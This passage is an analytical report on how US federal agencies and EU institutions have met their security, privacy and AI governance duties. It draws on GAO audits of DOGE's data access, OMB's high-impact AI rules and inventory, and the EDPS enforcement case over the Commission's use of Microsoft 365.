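FISMA applies to an agency's AI systems as it does to its other computer systems. GAO lists securing AI among the ten most important cybersecurity actions for the government to take. Poor security can make AI dangerous even if the model works well.

A thief who copies a trained model can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The danger is greatest where a government keeps a powerful model on its own computers. Many civilian agencies use models through a vendor's service, and a thief is more likely to steal those models from the vendor.

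Tampering with data is a more ordinary risk. If someone alters the income records that a fraud-detection model uses, the model may flag honest claimants and miss dishonest ones. An agency with good logs could find out who changed the records and which decisions to review, but an agency with gaps like OPM's might never find out.

People with a valid login can do harm too. For example, a police officer might use a face-matching tool to look up a former partner. Security rules limit who can run a search and require a record of each one. In 2026 GAO reviewed the access that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had to six agencies' systems. GAO could not establish the full extent of the access or whether staff had followed the security rules, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

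Some people would infer that agencies that neglect their security rules will also neglect their AI rules. Both kinds of rules require similar work, such as listing, testing and monitoring systems and keeping records. OPM's auditors rated its software inventory Level 1 because OPM had not finished writing procedures for keeping one, although OPM said it tracked its software by hand. An agency without a reliable list of its software will probably struggle to list its AI.

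However, the inference is weak because even a perfectly secure model can produce false accusations. Neither Robodebt nor the Dutch benefits scandal involved an intruder, and better security would not have prevented them. For the same reason, the EPA's Level 4 rating is not evidence that its AI is accurate or fair.

The causes of failure may also differ. Veterans Affairs has trouble partly because many of its systems are years out of date and hard to fix, but an agency that buys a new AI system can require logs and tests from the start. It can also focus on the few systems that seriously affect people, whereas a security team has to defend almost everything because an intruder needs only one way in.

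In other respects, AI rules look harder to keep. Security staff have a settled catalogue of controls, more than twenty years of practice under FISMA and an outside evaluation every year. AI staff work with newer rules, and for many uses experts still disagree about how to test a model. If agencies often miss security requirements even with that support, they probably won't reliably meet AI requirements with less.

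## How US agencies have kept privacy rules and answered auditors

Security rules mostly keep unauthorised people away from an agency's data, while privacy rules also limit what the agency itself may do with data it holds lawfully. These limits matter for government AI because it often uses records that people supplied for another purpose, such as filing taxes or claiming benefits.

### Two privacy duties

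The Privacy Act of 1974 covers records that a federal agency looks up by a person's name or an identifier such as a Social Security number. It limits how the agency may collect, use and disclose these records. For each set, the agency must publish a notice that describes the data, the people it covers and its intended uses, and explains how people can check and correct their own records.

An agency normally needs a person's consent to share their record outside the agency. The broadest exception is for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the agency's reason for collecting the data. Agencies and OMB largely decide what qualifies, as long as the agency names the use in its notice. For example, a benefits agency that wanted to give income records to another department to train a fraud-detection model could try to list that as a routine use. Experts consulted for GAO's *Artificial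 Intelligence* (2026) warned that such exemptions could let agencies use personal data in AI more extensively than intended.

People can sue under the act, but to win damages they must show that the agency broke it intentionally or wilfully and that they suffered an actual loss. Illinois's biometric law, by contrast, makes companies liable even for negligence.

The E-Government Act of 2002 added the privacy impact assessment, which agencies conduct and review themselves. Before an agency builds or buys a system that handles identifiable information, it must analyse how the system will collect, store, share and manage that information.

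### The 2022 review of 24 agencies

GAO's *Privacy* (2022) compared the written privacy policies of 24 large agencies with the practices federal rules call for. Most agencies had policies for publishing notices and carrying out impact assessments, but many had not fully made privacy part of how they manage risk or given privacy officials a say in whether a system holding personal data may start operating.

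Agencies and outside experts also told GAO why impact assessments often achieve little. Some agencies start them too late to affect decisions. Privacy offices don't always know which systems hold personal data, and they can't always make other staff do the work. Every agency had named a senior official for privacy, as OMB requires, but most of these officials had other main duties, such as running the agency's IT.

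GAO made 64 recommendations, two of them to OMB. Five months later, agencies had not yet carried out 62 of them, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity High-Risk Series*. By November 2025, GAO listed 36 as implemented and 28 as open. Some of the open entries had no update after early 2024, so agencies may have done more than the list shows. The Justice Department rejected the two recommendations it received but later carried them out. Veterans Affairs carried out all four that it received.

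As with computer security, agencies fixed many of the gaps after auditors pointed them out. But most of the fixes were new policies or strategies, which are weak evidence of what staff do when someone senior wants quick access to data, as happened in 2025.

### DOGE at the Treasury

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025. The order required agencies to set up DOGE teams and give the central DOGE office "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" and to software and IT systems. Members of Congress asked GAO to check whether agencies had applied their usual safeguards to these teams.

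GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (April 2026) covers the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which handles payments for most federal bodies. Two members of the Treasury's DOGE team gained access to the bureau's payment systems. One had a personal login and could view, copy and print data in three systems. The other could ask bureau staff to open any payment system and show the data on their screens.

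GAO tested how the bureau had applied 14 selected security and privacy controls to the employee with the login. The bureau had fully implemented five of them. It logged what the employee did, blocked unauthorised software and encrypted the laptop. But it had not fully implemented any of the five controls on granting and ending access.

The employee never signed the bureau's security rules. Staff are supposed to sign them before receiving a laptop, so when officials saw the employee's laptop, they assumed the employee had signed. The employee also left after 16 days without completing the security training, for which the bureau allows 60 days. An administrator mistakenly gave the employee the ability to change data in the system agencies use to submit payments, which lasted about a day. GAO found no sign that the employee used this access, and bureau officials thought the employee hadn't noticed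 it.

In one breach, on 30 January 2025, the employee emailed an unencrypted file to two DOGE staff at the General Services Administration without the required approval. The file listed the names of more than 350 people and the amounts the US foreign aid agency had paid them. The bureau's software did not stop the email because staff had set it up mainly to catch personal data going outside the government. Staff found the email only when they examined the laptop after the employee had left.

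The bureau considered the disclosure low risk because the file contained no Social Security numbers, addresses or dates of birth. That seems a fair description of the known harm. The control failures were more serious, because the same gaps would have been open to someone who wanted to alter payments or copy far more data.

GAO made six recommendations, and the bureau agreed with three. On the others, it replied mainly that it already had suitable procedures and that the employee worked for the Treasury, not the bureau. The bureau said the Treasury had since added a step requiring its own staff to sign the bureau's rules, but neither had given GAO documents to prove it. By September 2026 the bureau had implemented none of the six recommendations. Five months is a short time to reconfigure email software across a payments agency, but it should be enough to start checking for a signature before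 granting access.

### DOGE at the labor relations board

On the same day, GAO published a companion report, also titled *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), on the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. Two DOGE staff asked for access to seven personnel systems, and the board created accounts for two of those systems. But the staff never collected their laptops, and GAO found no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July 2025.

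This finding clears the board only for those three months. A member of the board's IT staff had told Congress that DOGE personnel arrived in March 2025, unlawfully entered the case management system and let data out. GAO did not examine that period, to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general. It also could not confirm what permissions the two accounts had, because the board had deleted them in August 2025.

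### Six agencies and 18 months

The broadest of these audits ran from March 2025 to September 2026 and produced the least information. According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), four agencies reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but did not give enough detail to show what team members could do in them. Two others, the Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs, did not respond when asked about access.

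GAO also asked whether the agencies had applied their security rules to the teams. The answers were patchy, as GAO's summary shows.

| Agency | Access to systems | Evidence that the team met security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Partial information | Six members had a privacy briefing and four completed security training; nothing on the rest |
| Department of Education | Partial information | Five of six members signed the rules; no reply about the sixth |
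| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial information | One background check under way and one from 2017, with no confirmation that the member passed |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial information | No response |
| Small Business Administration | No response | No response |
| Veterans Affairs | No response | No response |

Because documents are missing, nobody outside these agencies can tell whether the sixth member at Education signed or whether Veterans Affairs trained its whole team. This doesn't prove that either agency broke a rule, but their record can't support the claim that agencies keep their own safeguards.

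GAO had similar trouble finding out who worked for DOGE. It asked the White House and 25 agencies about DOGE staff employed by the president's executive office. Nine agencies sent detailed information and ten sent none (NOTUS, *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*). GAO eventually identified 206 people, partly from court filings and other public information. Officials said these staff received the same ethics training as their colleagues, but the officials did not respond to requests for training records and financial disclosures. GAO therefore could not verify that everyone had taken the required steps to avoid conflicts of interest (Newhouse, 2026, *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*).

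### Why agencies held back

*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) describes the reasons some of the six agencies gave. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO had no legal authority to audit an agency at the request of a committee's ranking member, its most senior member from the minority party. Democrats, the minority party, had requested this audit. GAO replied that it had "ample statutory authority" to do the audit and obtain the information. Who requested the audit seems a weak ground for refusal anyway, since GAO can also start a review on its own initiative, as it did for its report on AI and privacy.

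The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that GAO's requests were an "undue burden" and showed a "fundamental lack of understanding" of how the executive branch manages staff. The administration was phasing the bureau out, so the burden may have been real. But the bureau had already produced training records for some of its team, and producing them for the rest would not have taken much more work.

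The bureau, Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission also cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. An agency in court has reason to be careful with documents that could help the other side, but GAO must keep such material as confidential as the agency does, and says it has routinely obtained similar records from these agencies. The Treasury also faced lawsuits over DOGE but let GAO inspect its accounts and logs.

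Agencies have resisted GAO under presidents of both parties. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* notes that GAO complained in its 2024 annual report of regular delays at the Department of Education under President Biden. Cooperation has worsened at OMB, though. Gene Dodaro, whose term as head of GAO ended in December 2025, told a Senate subcommittee that month that OMB no longer held the meetings it used to.

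### An auditor has to see the system

Some people would accept lighter AI duties for government because auditors check its work, but an audit can replace regulation only if the auditor can see the system. None of the DOGE audits examined an AI system, but an AI audit would need many of the same records. For example, an auditor checking a police face-matching tool would want the list of users, the search logs and the accuracy test results.

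Missing records can also prevent auditors from seeing how a system was used. At the Treasury, the bureau could not list everything that staff had shown the second DOGE employee, because viewing data on someone else's screen leaves no log in the viewer's name. An officer who asks a colleague to run a face search would leave a similar gap. At the labor board, deleting the accounts removed evidence about access levels. Agencies therefore have to be required to create and keep records before an audit begins, including records of indirect use.

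GAO's lack of power also means that an agency expecting bad findings may do better by not responding. The Treasury bureau cooperated, and GAO published a detailed account of the bureau's mistakes. Veterans Affairs did not respond, so GAO could criticise its silence but could not report any faults in its controls.

GAO can sue for records, but in 2002 a federal judge dismissed its best-known suit, which sought records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. By contrast, the EU's AI Office can impose daily penalties on a company that obstructs an investigation. Audits can justify lighter duties for the state only if auditors have at least as much access to agencies as regulators have to companies.

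### Privacy guidance for AI

In January 2025, GAO brought together 12 experts, who identified 10 privacy risks in agencies' use of AI and 13 obstacles to dealing with them. One risk is that AI can identify people by combining supposedly anonymous datasets. Another is that an agency may reuse personal data for a purpose that the people it belongs to never expected.

GAO then compared OMB's guidance with the ten obstacles that OMB could reasonably address. In March 2026 GAO reported that the guidance fully addressed two of them (the shortage of skilled staff and the difficulty of expanding AI systems while protecting privacy) and partially addressed the other eight. For example, OMB tells agencies to test AI before using it, but doesn't explain how to keep sensitive data from leaking during the tests. It also requires agencies to consider privacy when they assess high-impact AI, but gives no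 specific advice on adapting the privacy impact assessment to AI.

In its main AI memo, OMB also told agencies to update their privacy policies by the end of December 2025 but did not specify which privacy risks they should consider. The memo lists things that can make AI risky, but OMB acknowledges that the list leaves out privacy risks, among others.

These results measure the quality of OMB's guidance, not how agencies behave. A well-run agency could protect privacy without more help from OMB, and guidance that tried to cover every use of AI would soon be out of date. GAO's standard for "fully addressed" was not especially demanding. On staff skills, for example, GAO gave OMB credit largely for encouraging agencies to recruit and train people, whether or not the agencies had done so.

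Still, OMB had notice of the problem from the 2022 review, in which 20 of the 24 agencies said they had trouble applying privacy rules to new technologies. Of those, 13 blamed a lack of guidance or expertise. GAO recommended that OMB help agencies share advice on new technologies and on impact assessments. OMB agreed, but GAO still listed both recommendations as open in November 2025. The 2026 report makes much the same recommendations for AI, and OMB did not comment on the report.

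## How US agencies have kept their own AI rules

Congress wrote US agencies' main security and privacy duties, but it largely left OMB to choose the safeguards for their AI. It required OMB to issue guidance and agencies to list their AI uses. Agencies apply the safeguards to themselves. Because these rules are almost entirely self-imposed, they are the most direct test of the premise that agencies keep their own safeguards.

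OMB first set out detailed safeguards in March 2024, under President Biden, in a memo numbered M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*. In April 2025, under President Trump, it replaced that memo with the current one, M-25-21.

### What the current memo requires

The safeguards apply only to high-impact AI, and each agency decides which of its uses qualify. In the current memo, OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including face matching by law enforcement, risk assessments of foreigners seeking to enter the country, medical diagnosis and the detection of benefit fraud. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overrule the official and must give OMB the decision on request.

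For each high-impact use, the agency must do seven things:

- Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real use. If the vendor keeps the model secret, the agency can send it queries and examine the answers.
- Write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
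- Monitor the system for errors and harmful effects.
- Train the staff who use it.
- Keep it under suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for existing systems. After that, an agency had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

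The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to apply the safeguards to any of their AI. The Pentagon must apply them to its AI outside national security systems but does not have to publish a list of its uses. OMB also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so an American version of Robodebt would probably be exempt. Because the memo creates no rights for the public, someone wrongly flagged for fraud by an untested model can't sue the agency for violating the memo.

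### What OMB kept and what it dropped

Both memos allow a waiver only if following a safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The chief AI officer must personally make that decision after a written risk assessment of the particular system. The later memo also kept most of the safeguards, which OMB had originally required by 1 December 2024. Agencies that missed that deadline effectively got another 16 months.

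OMB no longer requires agencies to notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them, offer them a human alternative where practicable, or test whether a system is less accurate for some demographic groups. Agencies must still address unlawful discrimination in the impact assessment, but they could do so without measuring error rates by race or sex.

A less obvious change affects which uses come under the rules. Both memos define the riskiest AI as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision. But in 2024 OMB presumed that a listed use qualified if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Only the chief AI officer could lift the presumption, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. The presumption now covers a listed use only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision.

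Suppose a caseworker considers a fraud score along with a claimant's payslips and bank statements. The score influences the decision, so in 2024 the agency would have had to presume that the safeguards applied. Today an official can argue that the presumption does not apply because the score is only one factor among several.

### The 2025 inventory

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase over 2024 at 105%. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gave a lower figure, evidently because it started from a higher 2024 total. Part of the growth reflects better reporting. NASA's count, for example, rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects.

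AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds OMB's data file, counts 445 high-impact uses, 12% of the total. Its breakdown by agency accounts for 443 of them, including 215 at Veterans Affairs, 114 at the Justice Department and 55 at Homeland Security.

The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 AI uses and labeled only two of them high-impact, while Veterans Affairs labeled well over half of its 367 high-impact. Some difference makes sense, because Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system and Health and Human Services mostly funds, regulates and insures. But a gap this wide suggests that the two departments interpreted the definition of high-impact differently.

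For each safeguard, agencies left the answer blank for more than 70% of the high-impact uses. Testing was complete for only 45 uses and in progress for another 82, and only 16 had an established appeal process. A blank does not prove a breach, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer these questions only for fully deployed high-impact uses. Veterans Affairs had about 90 such uses in April 2026, so roughly 120 of its blanks are probably legitimate. Agencies also had to send OMB their entries by December 2025, so many of the "in progress" answers may predate the compliance deadline.

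The answers on testing are harder to excuse. If an agency deploys a system before finishing its pre-deployment testing, people are subject to the system before the agency knows how well it works. OMB allowed this for existing systems until April 2026, but the original deadline was in 2024.

### What agencies did by the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied. The table shows some of the results, reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

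| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review and finished monitoring procedures |
| Veterans Affairs | Answered the safeguard questions for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
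| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory that did not give risk levels |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no update and did not reply |

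The duty to stop had some effect even though breaking it carried no fine. Labor, NASA and Veterans Affairs all withdrew systems, as OMB wanted. But these are the agencies' own accounts, and NASA's is not entirely consistent. A spokesperson said that its high-impact use had the proper guardrails, although the inventory listed two of them as unfinished.

Homeland Security and Justice matter most among the silent departments because together they have 169 of the 445 high-impact uses. A partial government shutdown had left Homeland Security working at reduced capacity for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, didn't accept that as an excuse, since the department had known about the deadline for a year. The department had also been working towards similar rules since 2024.

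One of Homeland Security's deployed high-impact uses is Mobile Fortify, an app for law enforcement operations. An agent photographs someone, and the app tries to confirm their identity by matching their face against a database. A false match could lead to an arrest, so the safeguards clearly matter here. The department would need to test the app on the kind of pictures agents take in the street, often in bad light, and give people it misidentifies a way to correct the mistake. Without an updated entry, the public couldn't tell whether the department had done either.

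The department may have legitimate reasons to keep some details of the app secret, but OMB tells agencies to withhold only those details and publish the rest of the entry. It also forbids them from hiding a use of AI to avoid embarrassment or conceal a violation.

### How a new label removes a duty

The Department of Energy's two reclassified uses were at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One was Copilot for Microsoft 365, an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook.

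While the department classified Copilot as high-impact, it had until 3 April to test the software, assess its effects, get an independent review of the assessment, and meet the other requirements, or else stop using it. In its April inventory, the department changed the label to "not high-impact". This removed all of those duties, so the laboratory could keep using the same software without completing any of the safeguards. The department didn't need a waiver, and nobody outside it had to approve the change.

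The laboratory was probably too cautious at first, and the new label is probably right. Most people use Copilot to draft emails or summarise documents, and OMB lists both tasks among the common uses that agencies may report in bulk. A summary of a long report is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

The timing doesn't show whether agencies changed their labels to avoid the rules, either. An agency trying to do that would make changes just before or after the deadline, but so would one checking its list properly for the first time. The EPA's reclassification of an AI-powered records management system could also be a simple correction. The agency first published its inventory on 10 February and posted a new data file on 7 April, four days after the deadline, according to EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026).

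Copilot is hard to classify because it can do many tasks. If a manager asked it to rank job applicants and then interviewed only the top five, its output could well be the principal basis for rejecting the rest. Hiring is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. A single label for the whole product doesn't separate that use from tidying up an email, and the public inventory doesn't show what staff ask the software to do.

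The larger concern is that agencies across the government presumed 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not. For each of these, about four others kept the label. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies gave the same reason, that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. She considers that definition extremely narrow.

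Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test is easier to apply and would cover the caseworker's fraud score. It would also cover a lot of harmless software, such as a tool that sorts case files by date, so OMB would probably need lighter duties for minor uses.

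### Waivers in practice

Agencies rarely use waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department did not classify the tool as high-impact, so the requirement it waived apparently did not apply.

Agencies have easier ways to avoid the safeguards than a waiver, so the shortage of waivers may not mean that they found the safeguards workable. If it did, it would undercut the claim that such duties damage state functions. For a waiver, the chief AI officer must assess the risk in writing, report to OMB within 30 days and renew the decision every year, and the agency must publish a summary. To take a listed use out of the high-impact category, a lower official only has to send the chief AI officer a written explanation. The agency is supposed to publish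 a summary of that decision too, but OMB's reporting instructions set out a procedure and a deadline only for waivers.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach. If they do, outsiders could at least see from the published reasons which safeguards agencies find hardest to meet.

### Homeland Security's waiver power

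A new AI directive took effect at Homeland Security in September 2026. It lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). One ban covers using AI to improperly surveil or track people on a large scale, or to improperly predict their future behaviour. The 2025 version also banned improper profiling by race or national origin, according to ExecutiveGov.

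A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". OMB's memo is government-wide policy, so the officer presumably can't excuse a high-impact system from testing unless the waiver meets OMB's own test. Nor can the officer waive the Constitution or the Privacy Act. But the memo doesn't ban particular uses of AI, so where Homeland Security's ban goes further than existing law, the condition doesn't stop the officer from waiving it.

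Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer could lift a ban without an independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, or an end date. He said a rule that provides for its own suspension is not a rule. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thought any competent officer could write a justification that explained away a conflict with other policies.

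The department could reply that a power to make exceptions takes away no legal right, because it wrote the bans and could repeal them at any time. It might also need an exception in an emergency, for example to track the members of a terrorist cell. But repealing a ban would require a new directive, which journalists and members of Congress could read. A secret waiver would let the department do what the ban prohibits while the text of the ban stayed the same. So far, nobody has reported that the officer has used the power.

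The ban could soon affect a real contract. That same month the immigration enforcement agency ICE, part of Homeland Security, awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behaviour before it happens. ICE told Wilkinson that it would assess whether any AI in the contract was consistent with the directive. The directive allowed uses that failed that assessment to go ahead with a waiver.

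### Civilian audits

In December 2023, GAO reported on the AI inventories of the large civilian agencies. Of the 20 agencies that listed AI uses, 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two had listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. In September 2025, it reported that three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations by that July. GAO's tracking page still listed the other 31 as open in April 2026.

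This rate is much worse than the one for GAO's security recommendations, but it overstates the neglect. GAO wrote most of its notes on these recommendations in 2024, and 15 of the open ones ask agencies to correct inventories that they have since replaced. The rules also kept changing. By July 2025, when GAO counted 94 current AI requirements with government-wide reach, the president had revoked one executive order and OMB had rewritten its main memo. Still, some of the old faults persist in the 2025 inventory. Agencies left the subject blank for many uses, and some did not keep the required ID numbers that let outsiders follow a system from year to year.

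GAO has also examined individual systems, including a Homeland Security cybersecurity tool that uses AI to detect personal information. The department had fully followed four of GAO's 11 key practices and partly followed five, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*, a repost of GAO's summary. The department had not documented the source of the data used to develop the detection feature or assessed whether that data was reliable. These practices come from GAO's framework rather than OMB's memo, so the department did not necessarily break a rule. But if the data was poor, the tool could miss personal details it was meant to catch.

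Agencies may also do little beyond what their policies require. GAO found that four agencies, including Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, were not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases, such as which testing terms to put in a contract. Officials said their policies did not require it.

### Ten Pentagon systems

The Pentagon has its own principles for what it calls Responsible AI. A deputy secretary set them out in 2021 as six tenets, which include testing and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 GAO reported on how officials had applied them to ten AI projects, including automatic target recognition. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026, though officials thought the true number was probably higher.

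GAO surveyed one official for each project in the summer of 2025. Six had identified risks in using the system in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). However, nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

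A team has to look for risks to find them, so the six that had identified risks are not necessarily the ones to worry about. The three that didn't know about monitoring are more troubling, although some of the projects were at an early stage. GAO warned that ten projects are too few to represent the whole department. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules, so a project can depart from them without breaching any duty.

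The Pentagon has also assigned few people to implement its tenets. The division responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest. A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. EconoTimes reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan for implementing the tenets were unfinished in April 2026. Defense Secretary Hegseth, whose AI strategy puts speed first, argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater danger than imperfect alignment. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on the council and staffing but had not carried them out by late October.

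### Missing paperwork or unsafe systems?

Most of these findings concern paperwork, such as missing ID numbers and late inventories, which don't directly hurt anyone. None of the audits measured how often a system makes mistakes. The findings don't show that federal AI is generally unsafe, or that it is less safe than similar commercial AI.

Some of the gaps are in the protection itself. An unmonitored system can become less accurate without anyone noticing, and a person it wrongly flags may have no way to correct the error if there is no appeal. NASA's unfinished monitoring and the Homeland Security tool's unchecked data are gaps of this kind, though neither is evidence that anyone was harmed.

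Testing is harder to classify, because the record is often the only evidence that it took place. Homeland Security may have tested Mobile Fortify thoroughly and failed to publish that it did, which would be only a paperwork problem, or it may not have tested it enough. Outsiders couldn't tell which from an inventory with no update.

The evidence gives mixed support at best to the premise that agencies keep their own safeguards. Several agencies stopped using systems because of OMB's rule, but some continued without meeting every requirement, and the departments with many of the most coercive uses did not show whether they had complied. Inspectors general examine each agency's computer security program every year, but OMB's memo provides for no such outside evaluation of AI. Each agency decides how to label its own AI systems, its own staff review the assessments, and its chief AI officer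 grants the waivers.

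## What the European Data Protection Supervisor found in EU institutions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) can order EU institutions to change how they handle personal data or to stop handling it, whereas no auditor can make a US agency follow OMB's AI rules. Most EDPS cases so far concern data rather than AI. But the EDPS now supervises the institutions' AI as well, so those cases are a reasonable guide to how the institutions will respond to that supervision.

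### Similar duties, much smaller fines

Companies and national public bodies in the EU follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's institutions follow a separate law, Regulation 2018/1725, which the Commission proposed and the Parliament and Council adopted in 2018. Its main duties closely match the GDPR's. An institution needs a legal basis for using personal data, may use it only for stated purposes, and must secure it, delete it when it is no longer needed, and protect it if it leaves the EU.

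The EDPS can reprimand an institution, order it to comply, ban a particular use of data, impose a fine or refer the matter to the EU Court of Justice, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). National regulators have similar powers over firms but can impose far larger fines.

| Breach | Maximum fine for a company | Maximum fine for an EU institution |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection: security, record-keeping and similar duties | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | €25,000 per breach, €250,000 a year |
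| Data protection: basic principles, people's rights, transfers abroad | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | €50,000 per breach, €500,000 a year |
| AI Act: banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €1.5 million |
| AI Act: most other duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €750,000 |

For companies, the limit is the higher of the two figures, except that small firms get the lower one under the AI Act. For the most serious data protection breaches, the fixed limit for a company is 400 times the limit for an institution, and a large turnover can raise it much further. A national regulator can fine a company for the original breach, whereas the EDPS can fine an institution under the data protection law only after the institution has failed to follow an order. Under the AI Act, the fixed limit for banned practices is about 23 times higher for a company than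 for an institution, and the EDPS can fine an institution without giving an order first.

### Microsoft 365 at the Commission

Commission staff use Microsoft 365, a package of email, video calls and office programs that runs largely on Microsoft's computers. It gives Microsoft personal data about the staff and the people they write to. In July 2020 the EU Court of Justice struck down an agreement that let companies send personal data to the United States, because US surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough. In May 2021 the EDPS opened an investigation to check whether the Commission was following the EDPS's earlier recommendations on Microsoft's products.

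*European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (EDPS, 2024) describes several infringements that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found on 8 March 2024. The Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which types of personal data Microsoft would collect or for what purposes. The Commission had also not ensured that data leaving the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) would have essentially the same protection abroad. Other infringements concerned unauthorised disclosures. Many of the infringements affected everything the Commission did with the software.

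The vague contract affected who controlled the data. Suppose the software records how long an official spends on each document. If the contract doesn't say whether Microsoft may keep that record or use it to improve its products, Microsoft can decide, and the Commission can't tell the official what will happen to the record. The same problem would arise if an institution rented an AI model from a cloud company without settling what the company could do with the prompts.

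The EDPS ordered the Commission to bring its use of Microsoft 365 into line with the law by 9 December 2024. By the same date, the Commission had to stop the flow of data from that use to Microsoft, its affiliates and its subcontractors in countries without an adequacy decision, which is a Commission ruling that a country protects personal data well enough. This second order mainly concerned countries other than the United States, which had counted as adequate since July 2023 for companies that joined a certification scheme, as Microsoft had.

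The EDPS gave the Commission nine months to comply, partly to avoid compromising its public tasks. Defenders of lighter duties for governments make a similar argument about operational needs, but the EDPS considered those needs only in setting the deadline and did not relax the duty itself.

The Commission and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Suing did not suspend the orders, and the Commission sent the EDPS a compliance report on 6 December 2024, three days before the deadline. Months of discussion followed. According to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025), the Commission made these changes:

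- The contract now specifies the types of data and the purposes, and Microsoft and its subcontractors may process data only on documented instructions.
- Data may leave the European Economic Area only for countries that the contract lists.
- For data processed inside the area, only EU or national law can require Microsoft to disclose it or to keep a request for disclosure secret from the Commission.

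Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, closed the case on 11 July 2025. In his letter, *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365* (2025), he wrote that the Commission was "now in control of what happens" when it used the software. The EDPS announced the closure on 28 July, and the Commission and Microsoft dropped their lawsuits the same day. The General Court removed the cases from its register in September, so no judge decided whether the EDPS had been right.

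The result was a real improvement, but less complete than "compliance" may suggest. Wiewiórowski accepted measures that the Commission had "implemented or scheduled", so some were not yet in place. He also accepted some data transfers made after the December deadline to countries without an adequacy decision, because they were limited and exceptional and because the law makes an exception for important reasons of public interest. A company would probably find that exception harder to use. The EDPS also said that it had checked only the provisions at issue in 2024, not the Commission's compliance with the whole regulation.

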